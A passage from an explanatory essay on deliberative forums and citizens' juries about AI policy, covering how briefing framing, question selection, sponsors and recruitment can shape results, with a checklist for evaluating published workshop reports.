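To measure a framing effect, workshop organisers would need to keep the different framings at separate tables. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that would adapt well. Participants completed a survey before and after reading a randomly assigned briefing packet, which described an AI system in either human-like or plain language. A forum about the size of Stanford's, with 500 people at tables of ten, could do this with two briefings. If answers at the same table had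 a correlation of 0.1, the forum would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. That is roughly half the change the Norwegian poll produced, so the forum might miss a subtle framing effect but would detect a strong one.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace real participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports a test with 498 simulated participants built from the South Korean panel's survey records. Their opinions did not match the real panel's at the start, and did not change in the same way.

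### In defence of informing people

Organisers can hardly avoid influencing people on a subject this unfamiliar. In the Swiss questionnaire, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27% did not know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. An ordinary survey records such people's first guesses, which also depend on framing because they may come from a headline or a film. Giving people time, facts and someone to question is a fair way to find out what they would think if they looked into it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that moderated discussion among varied participants appears to reduce polarisation, even on heated subjects. However, most of the evidence for that comes from in-person meetings, and the Stanford forum was online.

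The usual safeguards against bias help only partly. Three independent reviewers checked all the material for the British juries for bias towards accuracy or towards explanations, yet the ICO still conceded that the choice between the two might be false. The reviewers' task was to make sure that both options were presented fairly, not to question whether they were the right options to compare.

Letting participants choose the questions further reduces the organisers' influence. In Norway, each discussion group voted on what to ask the experts, and a moderator asked the most popular questions. Participants could therefore ask about subjects the briefing had left out. But a worry that only a few people shared would probably not get enough votes, and the organisers still chose the experts who answered.

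A concrete proposal also limits how much the organisers can invent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 Stanford asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the provisions of a Colorado law on AI. The control groups had 273 and 67 people respectively. Legislators had already written the text, so participants could judge actual rules rather than an invented scenario.

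### Checking a workshop report

A reader with only the published report can still find out a good deal about the framing.

- Find the exact wording of the question and its possible answers, then imagine being firmly opposed to the technology. If there is nothing to tick, "the public supports it with safeguards" means only that people preferred safeguards to no safeguards.
- Follow the numbers from the first invitation to the final group. The Norwegian researchers started with a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207. About 61% of those who took part had a higher education, compared with 36% of the people who did not. Reweighting by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but those weights did not correct for education.
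- See who wrote the scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 works and finds that only 20 used a workshop to create theirs. If researchers or a sponsor wrote the story, check whether it includes a version in which the technology fails, and one in which people manage without it.
- Look for the sponsor's interests in the conclusions, including conclusions that would cost the sponsor something. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* has an annex on its partnership with the AI company DeepMind, so a reader at least knows to look.
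- Check whether outsiders can see the materials. The organisers of the British juries published their witnesses' slides and full scenarios, and the Norwegian researchers offer anonymised transcripts. The Collective Intelligence Project is harder to check. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000.
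- Look for another workshop on the same subject by an organiser with different interests. Caution about AI in criminal justice turned up in juries for a regulator, in research by two British charities and in a Norwegian university poll, where parole had the lowest support of the three uses both before and after deliberation. No single briefing can account for that.
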